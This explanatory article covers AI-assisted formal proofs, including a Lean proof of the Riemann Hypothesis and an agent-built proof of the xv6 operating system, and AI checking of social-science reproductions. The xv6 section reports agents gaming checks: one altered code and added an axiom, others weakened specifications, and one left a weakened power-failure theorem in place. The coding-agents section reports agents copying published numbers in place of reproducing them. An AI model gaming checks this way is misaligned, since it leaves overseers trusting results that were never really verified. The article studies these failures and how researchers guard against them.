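Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. At one week per manuscript, a specialist would need about 15 working years to read all 719. Hiring more mathematicians would help only to a limited extent, because few people can follow any given topic. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* notes that some areas of mathematics have fewer than a dozen researchers, which was a problem before AI began writing proofs.

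Those few people also have other new papers to read. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. Some of that rise may come from authors becoming more open about using AI. Only 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial part of the research.

The writing in OpenAI's manuscripts varies a lot. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, said a senior colleague looked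 up a problem he had long found interesting, could not understand the manuscript and said that as a referee he would have rejected it at once.

Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, about one of the most prominent results. Its reply described the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This is poor evidence that the result is wrong, because language models often misjudge unfamiliar mathematics. The exchange suggests that asking another chatbot is not yet a good substitute for a specialist or a proof checker.

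### The Riemann Hypothesis in code

The Riemann Hypothesis is about the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum

1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

so ζ(2) is about 1.645. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all of these other points have real part ½. The first is at about ½ + 14.13i. Their positions determine how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate.

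One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. That is much weaker than the Riemann Hypothesis, but Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who proved it would have earned an instant Fields Medal.

Six weeks later Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had worked on with Anthropic's model Claude. By his account, the work began in earnest on 6 October, and combining several methods gave the breakthrough on 15 November. He released a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), but no ordinary paper.

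If his theorem is right, the conclusion of OpenAI's October manuscript is also right, since a zero with real part ½ does not have real part above 7/8. The argument in that manuscript could still be wrong.

### Who checked the proof

On 21 November, the day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities said in a joint statement that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code without finding an error, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Sutherland published the most detailed record of the checks, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated them and also found no errors.

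Two checkers accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, so it matters which checkers people used. Compiling a Lean file runs the official kernel on it, and all 175,187 files compiled. Two separate checkers, nanoda and con-leche, accepted the whole proof, nanoda in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three minutes. A fourth, lean4lean, accepted every file, although five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reported on 22 November that a second pass by the official kernel, over the complete exported proof, was still running.

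The joint statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also mentions a checker called con-ron. Both con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Those guarantees have a trusted base of their own, but getting a false proof accepted would have required an exploit that worked on several separately written programs, two of them verified.

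The communities also ran the checkers on an exported file that contains only the steps of the proof. This was a sensible precaution because Lean is a programming language, and a malicious Lean file can run commands on the computer that compiles it.

### Who checked the statement

A reader who doesn't understand the proof can still check what it proves. Mathlib already contained this definition:

```
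def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

Under the definition, every complex number s at which zeta is zero has real part ½, unless s is 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition excludes s = 1 because zeta has no value there and the library assigns it a default one.

Alpöge's final theorem is exactly this statement, so neither he nor Claude could have made the problem easier by choosing a convenient wording. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the match with two independent comparison tools. Sutherland compared all five main theorems with their intended statements and found that they use only Lean's three standard axioms. He also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. This test would probably have revealed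 a mistake that made Mathlib's definition too weak.

The 17 million lines may contain strange definitions of their own, as Meta's formalised textbooks did. That would make the code harder to learn from, but it couldn't make the theorem false, because the final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, which many people had already used.

The other main theorems cover a generalised version of the hypothesis for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but not for the wider classes of functions to which mathematicians also expect it to apply.

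### Where the proof stands

By 26 November there was still no conventional paper. Rubinstein had published a draft exposition of the methods, and Alpöge said he intended to explain the argument properly. Alpöge had mentioned 250,000 pages of material, and newspapers took the figure literally. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* describes a later post in which he said it was a joke. He also admitted that "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and that much of it might prove unnecessary.

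The hypothesis is another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems, and the institute still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, called the announcement historic but said that the path to real understanding would be "long and difficult".

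### Whether a proof that nobody understands is worth much

Many mathematicians object that a proof like this teaches them little. They had already said so about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, which they mostly believe. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it, and that understanding had been the point of the problem. Javier Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called it "terribly written". He is not a neutral critic, since he was working on the same problem with Alpöge and believes that OpenAI knew about their approach, which the company denies. But he was also unhappy with his own rushed, AI-assisted results, for similar reasons.

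The objection is strongest for Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster hopes that understanding why the equations break down would give researchers new tools for studying complicated flows, and perhaps better models of turbulence and aircraft lift. Knowing only that a breakdown exists would provide none of these, so a Lean check of the proof would not by itself help an engineer.

Knowing whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true is useful in itself, because mathematicians have spent more than a century proving theorems that assume it is. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime. The test was certain to be right only if the generalised hypothesis held for Dirichlet L-functions, the case that Alpöge's code covers. Mathematicians can remove that condition without understanding Alpöge's proof, but they need to understand it to use its methods on the wider classes of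 functions that it leaves open.

One reply to the objection is that mathematicians can establish a result first and explain it later. Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and he acknowledged a limited command of one of the areas the proof uses. In an Associated Press report reproduced in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Kontorovich said that a mathematician who works through a paper line by line should end up knowing why the result is true. He expects this proof to convince him because a computer has already accepted it and checks proofs much more strictly than he does, but he added, "I have to do the work."

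A machine check also gives people more reason to work through a hard-to-read proof. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* is scathing about OpenAI's claims in physics, but it accepts that a badly written AI paper may be worth digging through if it has a Lean proof of something new and important. Without such a proof, a reader may spend months on a paper and then find a sign error.

Nobody knows how often the explanation will follow. A company gets most of the publicity when it announces a result, while the explanation takes longer and earns less attention. OpenAI promised to fund workshops and conferences on results like these but gave no dates. Buzzard told a meeting at the Royal Society in late October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

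### Refusing to read until a machine has checked

In Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Buzzard describes a message he received on 11 July from a colleague called Akhil. An OpenAI model had found a counterexample that answered a 60-year-old question by the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, and Akhil sent a 12-page explanation. To protect his time, Buzzard replied that he did not read informal mathematics written by AI, and asked Akhil to formalise all of it in Lean.

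Four hours later Akhil reported that an AI had done so, in 1,076 lines. Buzzard first looked through the file to make sure it would not delete anything on his computer. He then took less than five minutes to check that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it really asserted a counterexample and that the proof compiled. This answered a question he had once spent a week working hard on.

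He had good reason not to rely on his own reading. A few days earlier, he had asked two AI models to write an exposition of some classic papers, and he missed a false claim when he read it. Another AI tool found the claim while formalising the text and produced an explicit counterexample.

Buzzard's rule makes the sender do the checking, which is fair when the sender has an AI that can do it in an afternoon. It would be less fair to a mathematician without access to such a model, or to anyone working in a field where Mathlib lacks the definitions. The rule is also more useful for deciding what to believe than for deciding what to study. If Buzzard had applied it to the thirty OpenAI manuscripts he looked at in October, he would have had only one to read.

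## Proving software correct in the xv6 operating system

Kevin Buzzard needed only five minutes to check a formal counterexample because its statement used definitions already in Lean's library. Software rarely has such a statement. No library defines a correct web browser, for example, so somebody has to write down what a program should do before anyone can prove it correct. Cade Metz, reporting for the New York Times on start-ups that hope to verify the world's software, gives this as one reason the work is harder than proving theorems. He adds that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program.

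### How a specification goes wrong

A specification is a formal description of what a program should do. For a function that sorts a list of numbers, an obvious one is that no number in the output is larger than a later one. This Lean code proves that a function meets it:

```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (sort xs) := List.Pairwise.nil
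```

The first line defines a function that discards the list and returns an empty one, written `[]`. `Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means every number is at most as large as each later one. An empty list has no numbers in the wrong order, so Lean accepts the proof.

The specification did not require that the output contain the same items as the input. It should require each number to occur as many times in the output as in the input. Requiring only that the input and output contain the same distinct numbers would allow a function to turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. If the numbers were payments, one would be lost. The correct requirement still doesn't limit running time, so a function that takes a year to sort ten numbers could satisfy it.

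All these specifications require too little, which makes the proof easier, just as an added assumption does in a mistranslated theorem. If a specification had required too much, for instance that each number be strictly smaller than the next, the proof would have failed, because no function could meet that requirement for the input 3, 1, 3.

### What the xv6 theorem covers

xv6 is a small operating system for teaching, modelled on Unix. It runs several programs at once on several processor cores, and its file system is designed to survive a power failure. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how they and a group of AI agents proved it correct. xv6 has 6,657 lines of code, which compile to 8,725 instructions for RISC-V processors. RISC-V is a published standard for the instructions that a processor carries out.

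The main theorem limits what can appear on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the machine may print only "hello world" or one of a listed set of error messages. The theorem also covers several other commands and combinations of them, and files that persist after a restart. xv6 was not written with verification in mind, whereas most earlier verified systems were designed or redesigned for it. One of the best known, seL4, runs on a single core, and its proof leaves out devices that write directly into memory.

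The theorem deliberately leaves some behavior unrestricted. If a user types a command that overwrites the program that reads commands, the theorem no longer limits what appears on the screen, but xv6 must still keep its own data consistent. If a user runs an unverified program in a sandbox that stops it from changing files, the screen may show anything until the next restart, because the program could print a fake prompt that looks exactly like the real one.

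The theorem also does not require the machine to print anything. A computer that froze as soon as it was switched on would satisfy it, just as the empty list satisfies the first sorting specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich deal with this through an ordinary test, running xv6 and typing the command. They did not prove that programs keep making progress, or that one program's secrets cannot leak to another.

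### How the agents proved it

Proving xv6 correct is difficult because many things can happen at once. Suppose two cores both add 1 to a shared counter that stands at 5. Each reads the counter, adds 1 and writes the result back. If both read 5 before either writes, both write 6, and one addition is lost. Programmers prevent this with a lock, which only one core can hold at a time. But a proof that considered every order of steps on eight cores, with interruptions from the disk and keyboard, would be impossibly long.

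Kaashoek and Zeldovich use a logic in which a proof about changing a piece of memory must first show that the code owns it. A function gains ownership of the counter when it takes the lock and must give it back when it releases the lock. Because memory can't have two owners at once, each function's proof can be written as if nothing else were running. A general theorem then combines these separate proofs into one about the whole machine.

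Anthropic's Claude Code agents wrote most of the proof in Rocq. The proof took 102 days and came to about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of xv6, though tools generated about a fifth of those lines. The subscriptions cost less than US$3,000, and the researchers also rented computers. The researchers typed 6,058 instructions to the agents, about three times as much text as their paper. Most of the instructions were short, but the researchers had to design the logic, choose the abstractions and decide which function should own what. The agents were good at writing proofs once these decisions had been made, but poor at making the decisions themselves.

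Some agents took shortcuts. One could not prove a function correct because the function contained a bug the agent had not noticed, so the agent altered the code and added an axiom. The project's automatic build lists the axioms behind the main theorem, which exposes added axioms like this one. Other agents rewrote a function's specification to make it easier to prove, until the researchers put specifications and proofs in separate files.

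If an agent weakens the specification of the function that writes to the disk, the proof for saving a file will fail because it relies on that function. People therefore don't have to read the 85,000 lines of function specifications closely. However, no other proof depends on the main theorem, so a weakness there won't make another proof fail.

This nearly caused a serious mistake. Near the end of the project, the researchers asked an agent to confirm that every part was finished, expecting it to agree. It answered that the proof about power failures was unfinished. The theorem assumed that the machine restarted each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, so damage from a power failure could not matter. Rocq had accepted the proof. An agent had recorded the problem in a design document, but in a long list that the researchers had not read in full.

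### From the specification to the chip

Between what a user wants and what a physical computer does lie several links, and the proof covers only some of them.

| Link | What supports it |
|---|---|
| What users want and the formal theorem | Human judgement |
| The C code and the compiled instructions | No trust needed, because the theorem is about the instructions |
| The compiled file and its copy in Rocq | Assumed; a short script makes the copy |
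| The instructions, run on the model of the computer, and the theorem | Proved |
| The model and the RISC-V standard | Assumed, apart from tests |
| The model and a physical chip | Assumed, apart from a few tests on one board |

Most proofs about software are about the source code, so their users have to trust the compiler that translates it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoided this by proving the theorem about the compiled instructions, which can look very different from the source. For example, where xv6 divides a number by 360, the compiler replaced the slow division with a shift, which divides by 8, and a multiplication, which divides by 45.

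A small example shows how multiplying can divide by 45. Suppose a computer stores only the numbers 0 to 255 and starts again from 0 after 255. Then 45 × 165 = 7,425 is one more than a multiple of 256, so the computer stores it as 1. Multiplying by 165 therefore undoes a multiplication by 45. For example, 135 × 165 = 22,275, which the computer stores as 3, and 135 ÷ 45 is 3. The method works only for exact multiples of 45. For example, the computer stores 100 × 165 as 116, but 100 ÷ 45 is about 2.2. The compiler used this method on much larger numbers, and the proof had to establish that xv6 divides only exact multiples of 360 there.

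Proofs at this level are hard to maintain because any change to the source alters the compiled file and breaks many of them. The project moved to a new xv6 version 26 times. A typical update took an agent 35 minutes and two instructions from the researchers. Few human experts would have been willing to do this work, so AI made a stronger kind of proof practical.

To understand the theorem fully, a reader has to read about 4,600 lines of the project's definitions, plus 21,000 lines of an official model of a RISC-V processor. That is under 2 per cent of the whole, but still a lot to read. Only about 1,600 of these lines describe the result itself, such as what each command may print, and the rest describe the computer.

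### Where the bugs were

The project found 13 bugs: ten in the core of xv6, one in its `grep` text-search program, one in the official processor model, and one in a tool that translates this model into Lean.

Several of the bugs in xv6 needed unusual timing or extreme inputs. One function sent the system's own messages to the screen, and another sent output from users' programs. Each function's proof assumed that it alone controlled the connection to the screen. When the researchers combined the proofs in Rocq, they could not give both functions ownership of the connection, because running them together could overflow a buffer. Another bug broke none of xv6's internal rules. A request to stop program number 0, which does not exist, marked an unused slot, so a program that later used the slot would stop as soon as it started. The researchers noticed this only when they tried to write down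 what the request was supposed to do.

The repair to `grep` shows that a specification can also record a compromise. The old version stopped searching when it reached a line of 1,023 characters or more. The new version carries on but still never finds a match in such lines, because the researchers did not want the program to use unlimited memory. The specification has to define these missed matches as correct behaviour.

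Two other bugs had survived because people had tested xv6 only on QEMU, a program that imitates a computer. Under the RISC-V standard, an operating system is supposed to switch on a certain memory feature before using it. QEMU starts with the feature on, so xv6 worked there without this step but would have failed on a machine that followed the standard. xv6 also omitted an instruction that clears out old program code, which some physical processors need but QEMU does not.

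The bug in the official processor model let one core accidentally restore an entry that another core had deleted from a table in their shared memory. The researchers found it because they could not complete their proof, and the model's developers agreed that it was a mistake.

### When the model is tidier than the machine

This mistake made the model less orderly than a real processor should be, so a proof failed and exposed it. The mistake of ruling out something that real machines do is harder to find, because it makes the proof easier and Rocq accepts it.

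Kaashoek and Zeldovich made this kind of mistake at least twice. Their first model of the disk carried out requests in the order they arrived, while QEMU sometimes reordered them. Their first model of memory also assumed too much order, with each read and write taking effect immediately. Suppose two memory cells, x and y, both hold 0. One core writes 1 to x and then reads y, while another writes 1 to y and then reads x. If each step takes effect immediately, at least one core must read a 1, whatever the order. But in many processors each core briefly keeps its own writes in a queue, so both can read 0. A program that is safe under the model can therefore fail on these processors.

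They found these errors by running 77 small programs on QEMU, and as many as possible on a physical circuit board and a simulated processor, and checking whether their model allowed every result. The tests turned up 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but changing the disk and memory models meant repairing proofs that Rocq had already accepted. Adapting one difficult part to the new memory model took agents about two days of failed attempts, followed by a redesign in which several agents reviewed one another's plans.

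The official model fixes the size and layout of a small cache of recent address translations, but these differ between real processors, and the emulator QEMU has already behaved in a way the model forbids. The memory model allows less reordering than the RISC-V standard does, so the theorem does not cover every chip that meets the standard.

The link to a physical chip is the weakest. xv6 is written for the machine that QEMU emulates, so the main test platform was software. The one physical board followed an older version of the standard, lacked some features xv6 uses, and had no disk of the kind the proof describes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich present the tests as a source of confidence, not as proof.

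### How well processors follow the standard

Even a perfect model of the RISC-V standard would describe only processors that obey it. *VSpector* (2026) describes an automated search for places where two RISC-V processor designs depart from the standard. The search checked 5,685 rules and found 73 bugs, 42 of them new. In six of the new bugs, the processor accepts an instruction code that it should reject. A proof about software would not hold on a processor that breaks a rule the proof depends on.

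After the search tool had audited its own results, 69 of the 217 remaining reports were still wrong. In 24 of these, the tool had interpreted the standard too strictly, missing an exception or a more permissive reading elsewhere in the text. People who turn the standard into a formal model can make the same mistake.

Engineers can also prove that a processor design is correct. *Granite* (2026) describes a method for proving that a design meets a roughly 700-line formal description of part of the RISC-V standard. If a proof about software assumes the same description, the two proofs can be combined, and readers no longer have to trust the description. They would still have to trust the model of memory and the program that writes out the circuit in the form that chip makers use. No proof can establish that a factory made a particular chip without defects.

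### Keel and an AI-assisted chip design

*Keel* describes a replacement for an older proof checker, which had a rule for simplifying comparisons of two products that looked obviously true but could fail on a real machine. The rule said that if a is positive, then y × a is less than x × a exactly when y is less than x. This is correct for ordinary whole numbers, but a processor stores numbers in a fixed number of bits. With eight bits, signed numbers run from −128 to 127, so 64 × 2 becomes −128. If y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, then y × a is less than x × a, although y is not less than x.

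Keel's developers could not prove this rule valid. It lacked the condition that the products must have enough room. The developers used Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to help with the proofs. Keel's guarantee stops earlier than xv6's, since its users still have to trust the C compiler.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Jason Hickey's account of designing a chip with AI agents, goes closer to the hardware. Hickey names the checker for every link between application and silicon, so one can count how much the proofs cover. The first version submitted for manufacture had 902 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. Lean-checked definitions generated 288 of them, or 32 per cent, and agents wrote the code for the others directly. The final version has 1,468, and nobody has yet measured that share on the finished layout. Hickey treats semiconductor physics as a separate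 discipline that the proofs do not cover.

Hickey also has a useful answer to the problem of long specifications. His agents write a simpler restatement of each theorem, and Lean checks that the full theorem implies it. The restatement may therefore be weaker than what Lean proved, but never stronger. For the faulty sorting function, a restatement such as "the output is in order" would at least be short enough for a reader to notice that it doesn't require the function to keep all the items. He specializes in formal methods and was reporting on his own project, so others may find this harder to do.

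### Protecting a specification is not enough

Several groups now prevent agents from changing the specification they are supposed to meet. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes a system in which agents write all the code and proofs. A person reviews each specification, and software then blocks the agents that implement it from changing it. He accepts that this protects the specification from tampering but does not make it correct.

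His agents had built a checker and proved that its decisions were sound. In one of his tests, a deliberate change swapped the commands that reported acceptance and rejection. The altered program still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof, because the soundness proof covered the checker's decisions but not the messages reporting them. The system now verifies the reporting step too, although people still have to trust the few lines that print the words.

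Companies have their own reasons to weaken a specification. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) argues that when a proof fails shortly before a release, an organisation can either fix the code or relax the specification until the proof passes. Relaxing the specification is hard to spot because it looks like a normal engineering decision, so the article recommends reviewing changes to specifications as carefully as changes to code. It also warns that a proof will confirm a bad design if the specification contains the same mistake, such as trusting an untrustworthy part of the system. But writing the specification forces people to state such assumptions early.

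### What this means for proofs about the physical world

To trust a theorem about xv6, people have to check its statement, the proof checker and a model of the computer, whereas a theorem about prime numbers requires only the first two. A proof cannot show that the model is right. People can only check that by comparing the model with real computers, and each test covers only the behaviour it produces.

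Computers are a favourable case for formal proof because engineers build them to a written standard. When a chip and the model disagree, engineers can check the standard to see what the chip should have done. Living cells and chemical reactions have no such standard, so a formal proof about them could be no more certain than the experiments behind its model.

Proofs that take little effort still help here, because researchers can correct a model without abandoning the work that rests on it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich themselves wrote the fix for the bug with the deleted table entries. When they adopted it, along with other updates to the official processor model, an agent needed 10.9 hours to repair the xv6 proofs. Two smaller changes to the processor model took 1.7 and 0.8 hours.

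## Re-running and repeating published social science

Engineers can check a processor against its written specification, but social scientists have no such specification for how people vote, learn or spend money, so they check a claim by reanalysing the same data or repeating the study on other people. Human researchers have done this often enough to show how many published findings hold up, which gives a baseline for judging AI.

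### The human baseline

In 2015 a group of psychologists called the Open Science Collaboration reported the first large test, in which it had repeated 100 published studies. Nearly all the original studies had claimed a statistically significant effect, but only a little over a third of the repeats found one.

A later programme, SCORE, covered economics, education, political science, sociology and business as well as psychology. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for it, and 865 researchers took part, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The main results appeared in three papers in *Nature* in April 2026, one each on reproduction, robustness and replication.

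Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, drew a random sample of 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 for their reproductions. They obtained data that the original authors had posted or sent on request for 146 papers, or 24 per cent. The share was 54 per cent in political science and 3 per cent in education. They could rebuild the data for some other papers from the original sources, and they tested 145 papers in total.

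| What the analysts had | Papers | Exactly the published numbers | Exact or close |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 83 | 75% | 88% |
| The authors' data only | 22 | 43% | 73% |
| Only the original sources of the data | 40 | 11% | 38% |
| All papers tested | 145 | 53% | 72% |

"Close" means within 15 per cent of the published figures, with a p-value no more than 0.05 away. Even with the original data and code, the team did not get exactly the published numbers for a quarter of the papers. It confirmed the exact numbers of about one in eight of the 600 papers sampled. Without the data, nobody can tell whether most of the rest are right.

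The robustness paper found that results often depend on which analysis a researcher chooses, as the German research institute LIR summarises it.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers, carried out on data that the original studies had not used. Most of the samples were large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time. For 49 per cent of the papers, the replication found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. About 40 per cent showed no significant effect, and about 10 per cent showed a significant effect in another direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so a variable that had seemed to explain about 6 per cent of the differences between people now explained about 1 per cent.

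This does not mean that half the papers were wrong. The teams repeated only positive results, and a study that overestimates an effect by luck is more likely to report a positive result than one that underestimates it. It is therefore normal for a repeat to find a somewhat smaller effect, even when the effect is real. The success rate also varied from 29 to 75 per cent across thirteen measures of success.

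Researchers also have to decide what counts as repeating a study. If an American study from 2009 showed people a picture of President Obama, a team today could show Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the new participants' country. The right choice depends on what the original claim was about, and reasonable researchers can disagree.

### Teams with and without ChatGPT

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested whether AI helps people check published work. They held seven one-day events between February and November 2024, where 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, worked in 103 teams. The organisers randomly assigned each team to one of three ways of working. The 33 human-only teams could not use AI, while 35 other teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. The remaining 35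 "AI-led" teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper, data or code themselves, although the organisers relied on their honesty about this.

Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a published paper, look for coding errors and run two robustness checks. The organisers used twelve papers containing errors that they had found but not yet made public.

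| Result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that ran at least one good robustness check | 94% | 94% | 57% |

A major error is one that could affect the paper's claims, such as a mistake in building the outcome variable. The human-only teams found more than twice as many of these as the teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant. This result is the most worrying because journals are more likely to give their checkers an AI assistant than to hand the whole job to an AI. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people who worked without AI may have tried harder, while the others may have left part of the responsibility to ChatGPT.

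The evidence for the gap is moderate. Teams varied widely, so a few very good ones could account for much of the human advantage. Comparing averages without adjustment gives a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold, but adjusting for skill, software and other differences between teams lowers it to 0.006.

All three groups missed most of the known errors. The average team missed about 85 per cent of them, and AI-led teams missed a larger share than the others.

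The AI results come from old models. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o through a paid ChatGPT subscription. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, was available by the later events, but it could not process files and so was of little use to the AI-led teams, as Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) explained in an earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*. People also had to pass files and error messages back and forth, and some later described invented answers and long, frustrating rounds of debugging. The journal version came out in June 2026, a year and a half after the last event, and calls the 37 per cent a lower bound on what AI could do.

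### Coding agents

A coding agent can open files, install software, run a script and fix it when it fails, all without human help. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the data and code behind 54 papers, mostly from leading science journals. They asked 221 questions, such as the size of a particular effect to three decimal places, and counted a paper as reproduced only if the agent answered every question about it correctly. Averaged over three runs, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6 reproduced 78 per cent of the papers, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex reproduced 36 per cent.

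Before the test, the researchers had run every paper's code three times by hand. They kept only results that matched the published ones each time, plus ten questions that nobody could answer because data were missing. The 78 per cent is therefore the agent's success rate on papers that do reproduce, and it doesn't measure how many papers in the literature do. An agent would probably do worse with the incomplete files that SCORE's analysts often had.

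Part of the difference between the agents came from technical problems unrelated to the statistics. Some scripts required the commercial program Stata, which was not installed. Others pointed to a folder on the author's computer, or relied on functions that later versions of a software package had dropped. Claude Code got round these problems every time. Codex gave up on 18 per cent of the questions, even after the researchers added advice on such problems to its instructions. Claude Code answered 93 per cent of the questions correctly and Codex 62 per cent. Codex scored only about 76 per cent on the questions it did not give up on, so wrong answers account for more than half of the gap.

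The 78 per cent is well above the 37 per cent that AI-led teams managed in 2024. The 2024 organisers had also checked beforehand that the results could be reproduced, so both figures measure how well the checkers did, not how reproducible the papers were. But the papers and the scoring were different, and Codex, a much newer system than GPT-4, scored about the same as the 2024 teams. The comparison supports the view that some agents have become much better at running other people's code, but it does not show by how much.

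The results on the ten unanswerable questions were less reassuring. One paper, for example, used a German and an American survey to estimate how many respondents had cheated, but its authors had shared only the German data. An agent asked about the Americans should therefore answer "No Data". Both agents got all ten questions right when they had only the data and code. When the researchers also gave them the published paper, Claude Code's score fell to 63 per cent and Codex's to 90 per cent, because the agents tended to take the missing number from the paper. An editor reading that output would have thought the result had reproduced.

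The researchers then added an instruction to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the paper's. Codex's score on these questions fell to 60 per cent. The instruction did not clearly make Claude Code worse. It scored 70 per cent, compared with 63 per cent with the paper alone, a difference of two answers over three runs of ten questions.

Agents may also remember a famous paper's results or find them some other way. Alizadeh and colleagues removed titles and authors' names from the files to make this harder. On an older set of 28 social-science papers, both agents scored 100 per cent with the names visible, but Claude Code scored 81 per cent and Codex 69 per cent with the names removed. A journal that uses an agent to check a submission should therefore withhold the manuscript until the agent has reported its own numbers.

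Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, set their agents a harder task. Without seeing the original code, the agents had to write a new analysis from the data and a description of the methods, and use it to fill in empty copies of the paper's tables. In early trials the agents could also see the published results, and they often copied them.

The test covered 48 economics and political science papers that people had already reproduced. The three best agents got the direction of an effect right about 85 to 91 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would be right about half the time. A stricter standard is that the new estimate must lie within 1.96 standard errors of the original, which is roughly the original's margin of error. The best agent, GPT-5.4 running in the open-source program OpenCode, met this standard for more than 80 per cent of the estimates.

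### A mistake that reproduces perfectly

Re-running a script repeats any mistake in it, such as the hypothetical clinic's faulty attendance count. A mistake like this can make an effect appear where there is none.

Suppose researchers ask 200 people how much they trust their neighbours, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of them have taken a community course. The survey company records a refusal to answer as 9, but the person who writes the analysis forgets this:

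```
def average(answers):
    return sum(answers) / len(answers)

course    = [2]*30 + [3]*30 + [4]*30 + [9]*10
no_course = [2]*33 + [3]*33 + [4]*33 + [9]*1

print(round(average(course) - average(no_course), 2))
```

In this Python script, `[2]*30` stands for thirty people who answered 2. Ten of the people who took the course refused to answer, and only one of the others did. With the refusals included, the averages are 3.60 and 3.06, and the script prints the difference, 0.54. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.02, and the paper reports that the course makes people more trusting. If the refusals are left out, both averages are exactly 3 and the course has no effect.

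This script prints 0.54 on every computer, and an agent that had to report the difference to two decimal places would get full marks for answering 0.54.

Writing a new analysis from the paper's description, as Kohler's agents did, has a better chance of exposing the mistake. An agent that noticed the 9s and dropped them would get 0 instead of 0.54, and somebody would have to explain the difference, but an agent that did not know what the 9s meant would make the same mistake.

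Brodeur's twelve papers show that results can be reproduced even when a paper contains errors. The organisers had reproduced the chosen results before the events with only small changes, such as updating a file path, although they knew that the papers contained coding errors, including badly merged datasets and uncleaned variables. The 94 per cent of human-only teams that succeeded had therefore reproduced results from flawed papers.

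### How much a second checker adds

An AI company could answer that agents are cheap enough for several of them to check each paper for errors. How well this works depends on whether they miss the same ones. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 10 per cent of 10 per cent, which is 1 per cent. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that both miss exactly the same errors, the share that both miss is

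0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent.

The second checker has then removed a little under half of the remaining errors instead of nine-tenths of them.

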